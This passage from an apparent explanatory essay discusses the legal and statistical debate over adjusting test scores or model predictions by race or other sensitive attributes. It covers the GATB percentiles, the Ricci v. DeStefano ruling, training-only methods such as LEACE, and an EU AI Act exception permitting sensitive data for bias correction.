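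### Whether repair is unequal treatment

Using race to repair records is arguably unequal treatment, since two people with identical records get different repaired ones only because their race differs. William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, made this argument about the Employment Service's percentiles, which he considered intentional discrimination that violated both the Constitution and Title VII. Others defended the percentiles as a benign classification, because their purpose was to open more jobs to black and Hispanic applicants.

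One defence of repair is that it corrects a faulty measurement. If a test underrates everyone in one group by a point, a member of that group is more able than someone outside it with the same raw score, and treating their scores alike favours the less able person. This defence is stronger than pointing to repair's good purpose, which doesn't answer the complaint of a white applicant who loses a job because of it.

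Whether this defence works depends on the test. For the General Aptitude Test Battery, the National Academies committee found that a formula fitted to black and white workers together was somewhat more likely to overpredict black workers' performance than to underpredict it, which counts slightly against the defence.

The committee nevertheless recommended keeping some form of score adjustment. The test's correlation with job performance was only about 0.3, and its mistakes kept more good workers out of jobs in the lower-scoring group. A study of 136 carpenters shows how both sides could use the same data:

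| | Black carpenters | White carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 8 of 16 (50%) | 11 of 71 (15%) |
| People who passed but worked poorly | 5 of 13 (38%) | 9 of 69 (13%) |

The first row supports raising black applicants' scores and the second supports lowering them. The numbers are small and the cut-offs were arbitrary, but unless a test predicts perfectly, groups with different average scores will usually differ on at least one of these measures.

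The committee also had practical concerns. Employers might assume that two applicants at the same percentile had the same raw score or would perform equally well. Some applicants might claim minority status at the job office to get a higher percentile, and not mention it at work. Any repair that relies on self-reported S creates the same incentive to misreport. If group 0 has a mean of 4 and group 1 has a mean of 5, a member of group 1 gains one point by claiming to belong to group 0.

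The Supreme Court restricted after-the-fact corrections in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had scored high enough, and the Court ruled that this discriminated against the candidates who had. An employer may do this only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. As federal policy narrows that liability, employers may find it harder to produce such evidence. Feldman and colleagues' firefighter data come from the New Haven exam.

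### Using S only in training

The Court also wrote in *Ricci* that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. This supports methods that use S only to build a model. LEACE, the group-blind map and regression without S all apply one rule to everybody, so nobody can say that the same record would have brought a different result for someone of another race. (Where the rule involves random draws, the chances are the same.)

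One objection is that the designer still chose the rule for its effect on racial groups. The CFPB raised a similar concern in its proposal, that disparate-impact liability leads some lenders to consider prohibited characteristics when they develop their policies, which it regards as contrary to the purpose of the law. On this view, the objection holds even if the lender never looks up an individual applicant's race.

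A second objection is that the employer in the height example reaches parity by using an irrelevant feature to infer people's groups. If the employer had marked down tall applicants to exclude men, a court would probably call height a proxy for sex. It is hard to see why the same formula should count as blind to sex when its purpose is parity.

A designer can reduce this problem by allowing only features with a plausible link to the outcome, though this makes the predictions somewhat less accurate. In the example, the employer would have to drop height and would again predict almost the same output for everyone. An employer who uses S openly keeps more accuracy, moving each prediction by only half a point, but the 1991 ban covers this rule most clearly, so the method that distorts the predictions least carries the greatest legal risk in American hiring.

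### European rules on sensitive data

EU data-protection law deals more directly with whether a company may hold S, because it restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list, so a company faces fewer obstacles in repairing data for gender.

The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for companies that develop high-risk AI systems, so that they could detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, extends the exception to companies and authorities that use such systems, and to those that develop or use other AI systems. It gives the example of risk-scoring tools for permits and licences, which can shut some groups out of public services.

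The new provision, the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, allows the use of sensitive data only where it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
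- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The exception is a permission for those newly covered and does not require them to look for bias. While the change was still a proposal, the EU's data-protection authorities recommended a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

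These conditions suit methods that use S only in training. A company could fit LEACE or a blind regression, delete the S labels and keep the fitted model. The conditions suit residualisation and ordinary transport less well, because these methods need S for every new applicant, so the correction never ends. It is unclear whether a company could treat each decision as a separate correction and delete that applicant's data afterwards.

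Johndrow and Lum's division of roles fits the ban on sharing if the agency does the repair itself and the developers can't infer race from what they receive. But deleting the labels conflicts with Johndrow and Lum's advice to repeat the tests over time, because a company would have to collect new labels to find out whether its repair still works.

The first condition may favour group-blind transport. If published census figures are enough to fit an effective repair, a company will struggle to show that it needs individual records of ethnicity. It could answer that its applicants differ from the census population, but it might need those same records to show this.

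Article 4a is an exception to data-protection rules that allows an organisation to process sensitive data to correct bias, but it doesn't determine which corrections are lawful under discrimination law. A European lender could therefore have permission to record applicants' ethnicity and still have to defend a repair that gives two identical applications different scores.
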